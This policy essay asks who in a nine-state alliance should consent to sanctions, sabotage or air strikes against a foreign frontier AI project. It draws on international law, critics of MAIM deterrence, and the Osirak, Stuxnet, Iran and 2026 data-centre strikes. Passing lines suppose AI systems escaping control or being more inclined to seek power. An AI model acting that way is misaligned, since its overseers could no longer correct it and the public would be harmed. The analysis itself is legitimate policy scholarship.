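Each member may stop selling chips to the tenth state unless it has promised otherwise, and even then many trade agreements make exceptions for national security. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) classes sanctions as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. The law doesn't require the members to agree on an embargo, but they would coordinate one to make it effective.

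Harsher economic measures, such as seizing the tenth state's reserves, would normally be unlawful. A state may take a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act short of force, only in response to another state's breach of international law. A state that never signed the alliance's treaty has probably committed no breach by letting a company train a large model. Lubin argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the Charter, the laws of war and international criminal law all do little to regulate military preparations in peacetime, including military AI.

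Sabotage can amount to force if it does enough damage. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, although Corn and Jensen point out that no state has said so. They think most operations to corrupt the data an AI project relies on, or block access to it, would stay below that level. Such operations could still be unlawful intervention if they coerced a state on a matter it is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed operations might avoid being unlawful intervention too.

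Kurosaki sorts governments by whether they think a cyber intrusion violates sovereignty even when it does no damage. France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, say any unauthorized access does. Most Western states require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself. A French partner could therefore consider an operation illegal even though British lawyers had cleared it, and a committee that ordered it in secret would have to choose whose law to apply.

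Kurosaki expects the law to move towards the French and African position, partly because states now regard their AI systems as assets they must protect. A joint project would also want to protect its systems. If its members claimed a right to enter an outsider's data centre and secretly sabotage its work, they would find it harder to call the same act illegal when someone did it to them.

A state may plead necessity, even if the target has done nothing wrong, when an unlawful act was its only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea seems to suit superintelligence, though Kurosaki calls it narrow and contested. It also fails if the state helped to cause the peril, and a member that had spent years racing to build AGI would have trouble showing that it had not. A member that had only ever tried to restrain AI would be in a stronger position.

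### Members that only help

Alliance members that help with a strike but do not carry it out may still be legally responsible for their help, though not for the whole attack. Under articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for helping another commit an unlawful act if the helper knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for the helper. Members are not responsible on this basis if the Council authorized the strike or it was genuine self-defence, because the strike was then lawful.

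Lending territory is riskier than sharing information. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes allowing another state to use one's territory for an act of aggression against a third state. A member whose air base the bombers used might therefore have committed aggression itself, and the tenth state could claim a right to defend itself against that member. Whether the data centre was a lawful target is a separate question. Just Security explains that the law on how states fight applies whether or not they were entitled to start fighting.

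A rule that members must agree before any operation exposes them legally, because responsibility depends on knowledge. If one member strikes without telling anyone, partners that had routinely shared intelligence with it can say they did not know what it intended, but after a vote they all know. It is unclear whether a vote in favour counts as help by itself, but anything a member then does to support the operation probably does, even if that member voted against it. A right to abstain therefore gives a member little legal protection unless it may also withhold its intelligence and close its bases.

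## The view that preemptive action should not be authorized at all

Every rule discussed so far assumes that some group of governments could make a good decision to attack an outside project. Many critics of MAIM doubt this. If they are right, the nine members should refuse to authorize any attack, no matter who asks for it or how the vote would go. Most of these critics object to sabotage and strikes but would keep sanctions, so few of them oppose all preemptive action.

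### Why a better vote would not help

Suppose the company in the tenth state is building a dangerous system with probability *p*, the system would do harm *H*, and a strike would remove a share *s* of that harm. If *C* is the expected harm from the strike itself, including any war that follows, the strike is worth it only if *psH* exceeds *C*. Members that cannot see inside the company have little idea what *p* is. If the company can rebuild, *s* is small, and if the tenth state has nuclear weapons, *C* may be enormous. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority vote hardly changes any of this, especially if all nine governments rely on the same report.

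With *p* at 30% and *s* at 20%, the strike makes sense only if its expected harm is below 6% of the harm it is meant to prevent. Someone who thinks the system could kill everyone might still support the strike, because a limited war is much less than 6% as bad as human extinction. The argument against striking is more persuasive when the members mainly fear domination by the tenth state, or when the war would probably be nuclear.

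### What outsiders can see

A government watching a rival's AI work can count chips and photograph data centres. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor guides to how close anyone is to superintelligence, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

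If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might wrongly conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence. They might also miss a real threat if a Chinese lab adopted a powerful new model design without constructing any new buildings. Arnold worries that a frightened government will prefer to risk a false alarm, since it could lose everything by waiting for better evidence. Each side knows that the other may reason this way, which gives both a motive to attack early.

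Better spying would help only partly. At least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and Arnold thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. An agent who can see a project's progress may also be able to steal its work, so the owners have reason to treat monitoring as theft. They might also spread false reports that understate their progress.

Since Arnold wrote, AI systems have taken over a growing share of the research inside companies, where outsiders have the most trouble observing it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and outsiders could not have made it from satellite images. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*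 had explained in June that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report that even specialists are finding the abilities most relevant to AI research harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, but the company in the tenth state might keep its best model private.

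Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, also for METR, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predict unseen text, using a sample of OpenAI's own code. They estimate that prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI published the figures in November, so outsiders waited about nine months for the clearest evidence of the change, and got it only because the company chose to share it. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said the decision took some thought because the figures help competitors. A company that feared an air raid would have a much stronger reason to keep such figures secret.

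People who have seen the figures still disagree about what caused the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information explains most of it. On this account, OpenAI fixed problems that had held back its training for two years, and the ordinary human research from those years paid off at once. gw does not claim to be sure of this, but considers it the explanation that others have to improve on. An alliance whose red line was AI-led research would have to settle the same question about a foreign company, probably with less data.

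Counting chips may also become less useful. Mowshowitz quotes a METR commentator who thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

### Vague red lines and the risk of escalation

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. China and the United States each have hundreds of AI-related sites, more than the other could hit without nuclear weapons. A government that moved fast enough might also finish its system before anyone attacked, and then use it to prevent the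 attack. They expect "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which rivals watch each other with near paranoia.

The point about hundreds of sites matters less in the nine-member case, because a single company in a mid-sized country may do most of its training in one or two places. The missing threshold is a problem regardless of the target.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and checks MAIM against them, with the United States and China in mind:

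| Condition | Problem for MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can take the dangerous step without crossing the red line | A model built for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, and can improve after training |
| Rivals can monitor the red line | They need inspections, but could obtain them only by threats that already depend on monitoring |
| Rivals can state the red line clearly | Progress is gradual, so a project can advance in steps too small to justify an attack |
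| The attacker is able to stop the project | Developers can restart from a saved copy, so sabotage mostly causes delay |
| The attacker is willing to act | Open attacks risk retaliation and a wider conflict |
| The threatened loss outweighs the gain | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead it to accept extreme risks |

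An alliance's decision rule mainly affects its willingness to act. A lower threshold for consent makes the threat of action more credible, but it does not make the company's work easier to detect or harder to restart.

Abecassis reports that in the war games he knows of, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects through sabotage. He had not seen espionage, cyberwarfare or missile strikes halt AI development, though he admits the sample is small. To threaten more than a delay, a state might have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which could turn a dispute over a data centre into a general war.

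Yet Abecassis wants states to keep the option of force. He would draw the red line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. He later helped draft MIRI's agreement, which sets a low limit on training and includes a right to strike. His objections are therefore much stronger against waiting until AI systems do all the research than against enforcing a limit that inspectors can check.

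The victim of an attack can also deter the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the first Trump administration declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Missiles would be even more dangerous. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if China fired a conventional long-range missile at a data centre, the United States apparently could not tell that the warhead wasn't nuclear.

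Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also puts numbers on how uncertain MAIM is. The estimates assume that the United States is ahead and China wants to stop it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
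- If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. So for every three attacks that led to a settlement, two would lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers. These figures are one researcher's rough guesses, and a tenth state without nuclear weapons would be more likely to give way. But they help explain why someone could find MAIM's logic plausible and still not want an alliance to rely on it.

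### The reply by Hendrycks and Khoja

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025, before Delaney's estimates appeared. Their most successful reply concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that a state might not know who had attacked it and might be unable to hit back. Those problems would weaken a threat of retaliation, which MAIM does not rely on.

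They agree with Arnold and the RAND researchers that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, they argue, rivals would be just as frightened and badly informed, and would have no agreed steps between doing nothing and attacking. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks MAIM creates the danger, but it is less useful to the nine members when they have to decide whether to bomb a building on the evidence they have.

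Hendrycks and Khoja say that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Courts likewise enforce laws that require only "reasonable" behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and want governments to keep clarifying what they would not tolerate. If talks fail, mild sabotage can warn a rival that it has gone too far. This largely answers the objection that vague red lines cannot deter, but it does not explain how nine governments would agree that the company had crossed one. A member might also regard a "warning" as the start of a war it never approved.

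The RAND researchers had also argued that a rival has little reason to stop, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as losing it to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a rival that carried on, because it could push the rival towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. They add that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground. That is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether states can do serious damage, at least while AI needs such large sites, but it doesn't show that the damage would last.

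If the rival ignored milder measures and protected its sites, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of its hostile intentions. But a government that only feared an attack would protect its sites too. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that no first strike against it can succeed. An alliance that followed Hendrycks and Khoja's advice would see a country taking these precautions as an aggressor.

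They say least about how a nuclear-armed state would respond to an attack. They think rational states that do not cooperate will inevitably escalate. That may explain why a crisis would begin, but not why an alliance should expect a strike to end it. This objection remains the strongest reason to refuse authorization when the target is a nuclear-armed tenth state.

### Whether deterrence is safer than a race

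If an alliance gives up force, its members may try to outrun the outside project instead. Hendrycks and Khoja think mutual deterrence would be safer than an all-out race, because each side could see and disable the other's projects. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find some merit in this, because deterrence might slow the most advanced projects and allow more time to make AI safe, and because a race also raises the risk of nuclear war. They cannot say which risk is greater and leave open whether states should adopt deterrence.

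Opponents of authorization worry mainly that the milder options will stop working. Important AI projects will probably become more secure, and they may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, only a missile strike would be left. A government might then fire at a data centre where it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced system. An alliance that had approved only sabotage would face the same choice, and members that had agreed to sabotage might come under pressure to accept a strike.

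Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. In the meantime, governments may want AI systems that are good at defeating an adversary, and systems trained for that could be more inclined to seek power. The time gained would therefore be valuable only if states used it to reach an agreement.

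### What the critics would do instead

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states could agree not to build superintelligence even if they could not check on each other perfectly. In their example, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If *r* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*r* on average and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), so a state does better by holding back when *r* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

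The result depends on the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give 5 points for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for being left behind, which raises the threshold to a one-third chance that the other side will also hold back. They warn that only the order of such numbers means much. If a government prefers winning the race to joint restraint, as many advocates of racing assume, no level of trust is enough to make restraint its better choice. A tenth state that has refused to join any agreement may well have this preference.

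To build trust, Katzke and Futerman would combine satellite monitoring with auditors, whistleblowers and controls on the chips themselves. They admit that more efficient algorithms would make a secret project harder to detect, and the evidence from 2026 makes that concern more pressing. They doubt that an agreement would need military enforcement, because the prospect of conflict might be enough to deter violations. But this deterrence would still rely on states fearing an attack, even if no treaty authorized one.

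Other critics acknowledge that limits need enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation to both racing and deterrence, but think enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps respond to quite small violations. They find few concrete proposals and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Alliance members would still have to decide who must agree to the sanctions, though less would be at stake if they were wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless someone could both detect violations and stop them. Sanctions alone would probably not stop a company that already has the chips it needs.

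Resilience requires much less agreement. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI so that neither falls far behind, and above all prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue for making the AI industry more resilient without slowing American progress. Brian Jackson, also of RAND, argues that countries that don't develop advanced AI first could pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding its risks.

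A state can strengthen its power grid or disperse its data centres without anyone's consent, and no one has to enforce the decision. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes states will still have a chance to act later. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gains an overwhelming advantage at once. OpenAI's figures make gradual progress look less certain, although predicting text better is very different from being able to disarm a rival. If a system escaped control and could defeat every defence, resilience would not be enough, and the alliance members that most feared this would be the least willing to give up force.

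A promise not to attack, like a voting rule, would need enforcement within the alliance. For the promise to be believable, the other eight members would have to be ready to withhold intelligence from an ally that tried to break it, close their airspace to that ally and perhaps sanction it, even if some of them privately hoped the strike would succeed.

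## Whether strikes and sabotage have worked, from Osirak to the data centre attacks of 2026

How much the nine members should argue over consent depends partly on what an attack would achieve. If strikes and sabotage rarely stop a project, the alliance gives up little by making them hard to authorize. If they work, but only before some deadline, a slow vote could make the members miss their only chance. An attack could also delay a project temporarily but make its owners work harder and in secret from then on.

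No state is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to stop it from producing a dangerous system. The evidence on whether this would work comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, above all Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and from attacks on data centres during the war with Iran in 2026.

### The Osirak reactor

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq the research reactor that became known as Osirak. Iraq had asked for a different type, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and supplied one much less suited to making plutonium, as Reiter (2005) recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors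 from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would visit the reactor, and French technicians would work there until 1989.

The danger depended on how much plutonium the reactor could make, and the estimates that Reiter collects differ by a factor of eight. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so the estimates imply very different waiting times:

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
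|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq's own scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

The US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. But Time's *Attack* reported that Israeli ministers had an intelligence report that Iraq might start making two or three small weapons within a year.

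Reiter thinks Iraq could hardly have diverted plutonium in secret. Diverting enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. The reactor would also have used so much extra fuel that France would have noticed and could have stopped deliveries. Critics of the inspections argued that Iraq could shut inspectors out on a pretext, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on during those months, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

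Israel had disguised the purpose of its own reactor at Dimona, the Arms Control Association points out, so it knew how such deceptions worked and had reason to distrust appearances. After the raid, its government cited sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt", in a statement reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981). But when Washington asked for specifics, Israel gave only vague worst-case scenarios. American officials found no evidence of the "secret bunker" Israel had described beneath the reactor, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021). If Israel had needed consent from its main ally before the raid, Washington might have had to decide on equally thin evidence.

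### How the Israeli cabinet decided

Israel spent years asking France, Italy, West Germany and the United States to stop or limit Iraq's Osirak reactor project. In April 1979, saboteurs set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the reactor's cores before France could ship them. In June 1980 an Egyptian engineer who worked for Iraq was murdered in his Paris hotel room, and that August three bombs went off at an Italian supplier. Many people blamed Israeli intelligence, though Ford, in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, notes that the French authorities were unconvinced about the murder. France still delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1980.

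On 28 October 1980 the Israeli cabinet voted ten to six to bomb the Osirak reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin prevailed with the support of Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir and Agriculture Minister Ariel Sharon. The opponents included Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin (a former military chief of staff), Interior Minister Yosef Burg and Education Minister Zevulun Hammer. They feared that a strike would damage relations with the United States. According to Makovsky and Holt-Ivry, the intelligence chief, Shlomo Gazit, had also opposed a strike two years earlier.

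The vote approved the raid in principle but did not set a date, and the situation changed over the next seven months. Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition, learned that Begin had planned the raid for 10 May 1981, the day of the deciding round of France's presidential election, and urged him not to go ahead. Peres expected François Mitterrand to win and saw signs that he would make the reactor militarily harmless. Mitterrand won, and Begin launched the raid four weeks later. Most of the ministers found out when Begin called them together on 7 June and told them that the planes were on their way, and Time quotes one of them as muttering, "You mean Syria."

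Israel faced an election of its own on 30 June, and Begin had trailed Peres in the polls in May. Ford concludes that domestic politics was the main reason for ordering the strike, although he also thinks the threat was real. Begin believed Peres would never attack, so his own last chance to act may have depended on the Israeli election as much as on the reactor. An alliance that authorizes a strike months ahead and leaves the date to one government risks letting that government's domestic politics decide the timing. It could reduce this risk by making the authority lapse after, say, sixty days, or whenever the target's government or suppliers change.

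### The raid and the response

Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, before it began operating. Israel lost no aircraft, and a French technician died. The bombs wrecked the containment vessel and the control room but did little or no damage to many underground components, according to the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983).

On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The resolution condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, recognized Iraq's right to redress and called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under international safeguards, but it imposed no sanctions. Iraq had negotiated the text directly with the United States and accepted a compromise that the CIA considered moderate.

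The United States had supplied the F-16s on condition that Israel use them only in legitimate self-defence. It voted for the resolution and suspended deliveries of more jets, according to The Jerusalem Post. On 12 June President Reagan approved a strategy from his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", the University of Maryland's *Osirak Air Raid* reports. Reagan's national security adviser told him that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law and could treat the matter as political. In September 1982 the American delegation walked out of an IAEA conference that had rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States resumed full participation in the agency the following February.

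The raid surprised the Reagan administration, although the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, had warned its predecessor about such an attack. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* recounts that in July 1980 he said Israel might act alone within six months. Lewis later blamed a gap in the new administration's "institutional memory", a phrase from one of his cables quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021). Israel had therefore warned its ally without asking for permission, used the ally's aircraft and faced only mild consequences. An AI alliance member that expected similar treatment would have little reason to wait for a vote.

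### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. Jeremy Tamsett makes the most careful defence that Reiter discusses, arguing that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which posed problems it could not solve. The American weapons inspectors who searched Iraq after 2003 gave this some support, writing in their report that the raid and Iraq's failure to rebuild the reactor "compelled" it to pursue enrichment in secret (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

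Reiter thinks that the Osirak reactor would not have led to a bomb and that the raid may have sped up the programme. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The deception worked, and in June 1983 the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq.

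Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, about 17 times as many people and 25 times as much money. He cites Jafar's memoirs and a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist. Hamza is a doubtful witness. Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar, and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, came to think he exaggerated. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives only a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The programme clearly grew a great deal, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

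*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on newer Iraqi sources, takes a middle position. It describes Iraq's efforts before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). The raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The scientists wasted much of their effort, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

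This account fits the evidence best, because it explains both the growth of the programme and its failure to produce a bomb by 1991. Jafar had expected to have enough enriched uranium for one weapon by 1993 or 1994. The war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and then the inspections, stopped him, and Israel could not have planned on either when it bombed the reactor.

A simple formula shows when the delay from an attack outweighs the owners' increased determination. Suppose a project needs *T* more years, an attack halts it for *d* years, and its owners then work *a* times as fast. It finishes after *d* + *T*/*a* years, so the attack gains time only if *d* is greater than *T*(1 − 1/*a*). If the project was ten years from success and afterwards goes twice as fast, the attack has to halt it for more than five years. Spending 25 times as much money does not make *a* equal to 25, as Iraq's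 inefficiency shows. But a programme that had little effort behind it can speed up far more than one already working at full capacity.

### What so few attacks can show

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three limited attacks on nuclear facilities that either took place outside a war between the builder and the attacker or were aimed narrowly at the programme. They are the Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Osirak, and Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. Even if all three had succeeded, that would prove little, because a method that works half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

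States have considered attacking nuclear programmes much more often than they have done so. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys both kinds of case and describes attacks as relatively rare. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, statistically compares pairs of states from 1941 to 2000. It counts serious plans as well as attacks, which gives it more cases. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. How vulnerable the facilities were and how badly the target might retaliate made no clear difference.

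That study explains when governments use force, but not whether force works. If governments choose targets by how frightened they are, and give less weight to whether bombing will achieve anything, less frightened partners could usefully insist on knowing what it would achieve before they consent. The finding also makes the effects of past attacks harder to judge. Countries that are attacked are likely to be unusually hostile and determined already, so their later efforts to get a bomb may partly reflect that rather than the attack.

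Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may give up because rebuilding is too expensive. One with a partly developed programme may either give up or rebuild. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has stronger reasons to do so. In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer warned that attacking Iran might hasten an Iranian bomb.

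### Stuxnet and the bombing of Iran

Most analysts think the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2010 that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. In 2012 David Sanger of The New York Times reported an internal American estimate that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years, though he added that some experts thought this estimate too high.

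The worm also escaped from Natanz and spread around the world, which exposed the operation. Sanger reports that American officials suspected Israel had changed the code, but were unsure whether their own side had taken part. If two close allies could lose track of who had changed the code in a joint secret operation, a committee acting for nine governments should at least require a second approval for every change.

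Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists in June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June with its heaviest conventional bombs. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Outsiders also knew less about what remained after the attacks, because IAEA inspectors had lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade.

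Israel told the United States before attacking Iran, and Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called the attack unilateral. Before its own strikes, the United States told Britain but did not ask it to take part. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, immediately argued that the campaign might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. Chellaney opposed the attack, and events since have not shown whether the prediction was right.

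On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Governments go to war for more than one reason, but a second campaign so soon suggests that the first had only delayed what the attackers saw as the danger. An alliance asked to approve one strike should therefore consider whether it is in effect approving several.

Iran answered by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries, including Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Some were aimed at American bases and others were not. The member on the tenth state's border fears roughly this kind of retaliation.

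### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another drone came down near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, but it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls the attacks the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Four days later American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, according to Opinio Juris.

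The Intercept reports that Amazon told customers the strikes had caused structural damage and cut power to its equipment, and that firefighting had caused further water damage. Banking services and food-delivery apps failed in the UAE, where the sites were still not working normally on 11 March, ten days later. Amazon urged customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions. Many services could do so because cloud companies keep copies in several places, but the continuing disruption suggests that others could not move quickly. Backups in neighbouring buildings protect well against a fire in one of them, but less well against attacks on two of them on the same day.

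It would be a mistake to conclude that a few cheap drones can stop an AI project. Amazon's sites form what the industry calls a cloud region, a group of data centres that serves customers in one part of the world. A site for training frontier models is built for a different job:

| | Cloud region | AI training site |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Services for thousands of customers | A few very large computations |
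| Why the location matters | Closeness to users, to reduce lag | Power, land and room for chips |
| What a strike interrupts | Banking, deliveries, public services | The training run |
| What lets work resume | Copies of data in other regions | A saved copy of the model and enough chips elsewhere |

The Intercept describes an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana, with 500,000 chips, that Anthropic used in building Claude. A company that lost a site like that could keep its saved model but would struggle to replace half a million chips. Destroying a training site should therefore delay a project longer than the Gulf strikes delayed most of Amazon's customers. Training sites and sites that serve the public are not entirely separate, however, since companies can use the same chips for both. UNIDIR says large data centres are extremely expensive to defend against physical attack.

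### Whether a data centre is a lawful target

*Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security, applies the law on targeting to the Gulf strikes. A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

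Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt reply that an attacker has to establish that role before it fires. No public evidence shows that any army was using the sites. If no army was using them or was almost certain to use them later, the strikes were unlawful. Opinio Juris goes further and calls them likely war crimes.

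Lawyers disagree more about sites that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so an attacker need not count the loss of the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that loss, and must not attack if it would be excessive. If the army has backed up its data elsewhere, destroying one copy achieves little, so the same civilian harm is harder to justify.

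The company's data centre in the tenth state would be difficult to attack lawfully under either view. The alliance objects to it because the company is training a dangerous model there, but that training does not contribute to anyone's military action. The mere possibility that the tenth state's army will use the model one day is not enough. The alliance's case would be stronger if the site were already improving software that the army used in a current war. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, told The Intercept that this could make a training site a target, but that having trained such a model in the past would not.

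A strike could have the support of all nine members and still hit an unlawful target. Security Council permission to use force would not by itself make a civilian building a military target. Any consent procedure would therefore need a separate legal review of the target.

### How far these cases apply to an AI project

The nuclear record is most useful where an AI project depends on equipment it cannot make. Osirak stayed in ruins largely because France declined to rebuild it. The CIA had thought French engineers could do so in one to three years. If the company in the tenth state imports its chips, the damage from a strike would likewise last only as long as the suppliers refused to replace them. The suppliers' governments would then matter more than the government carrying out the strike, and their consent would be worth getting before the attack.

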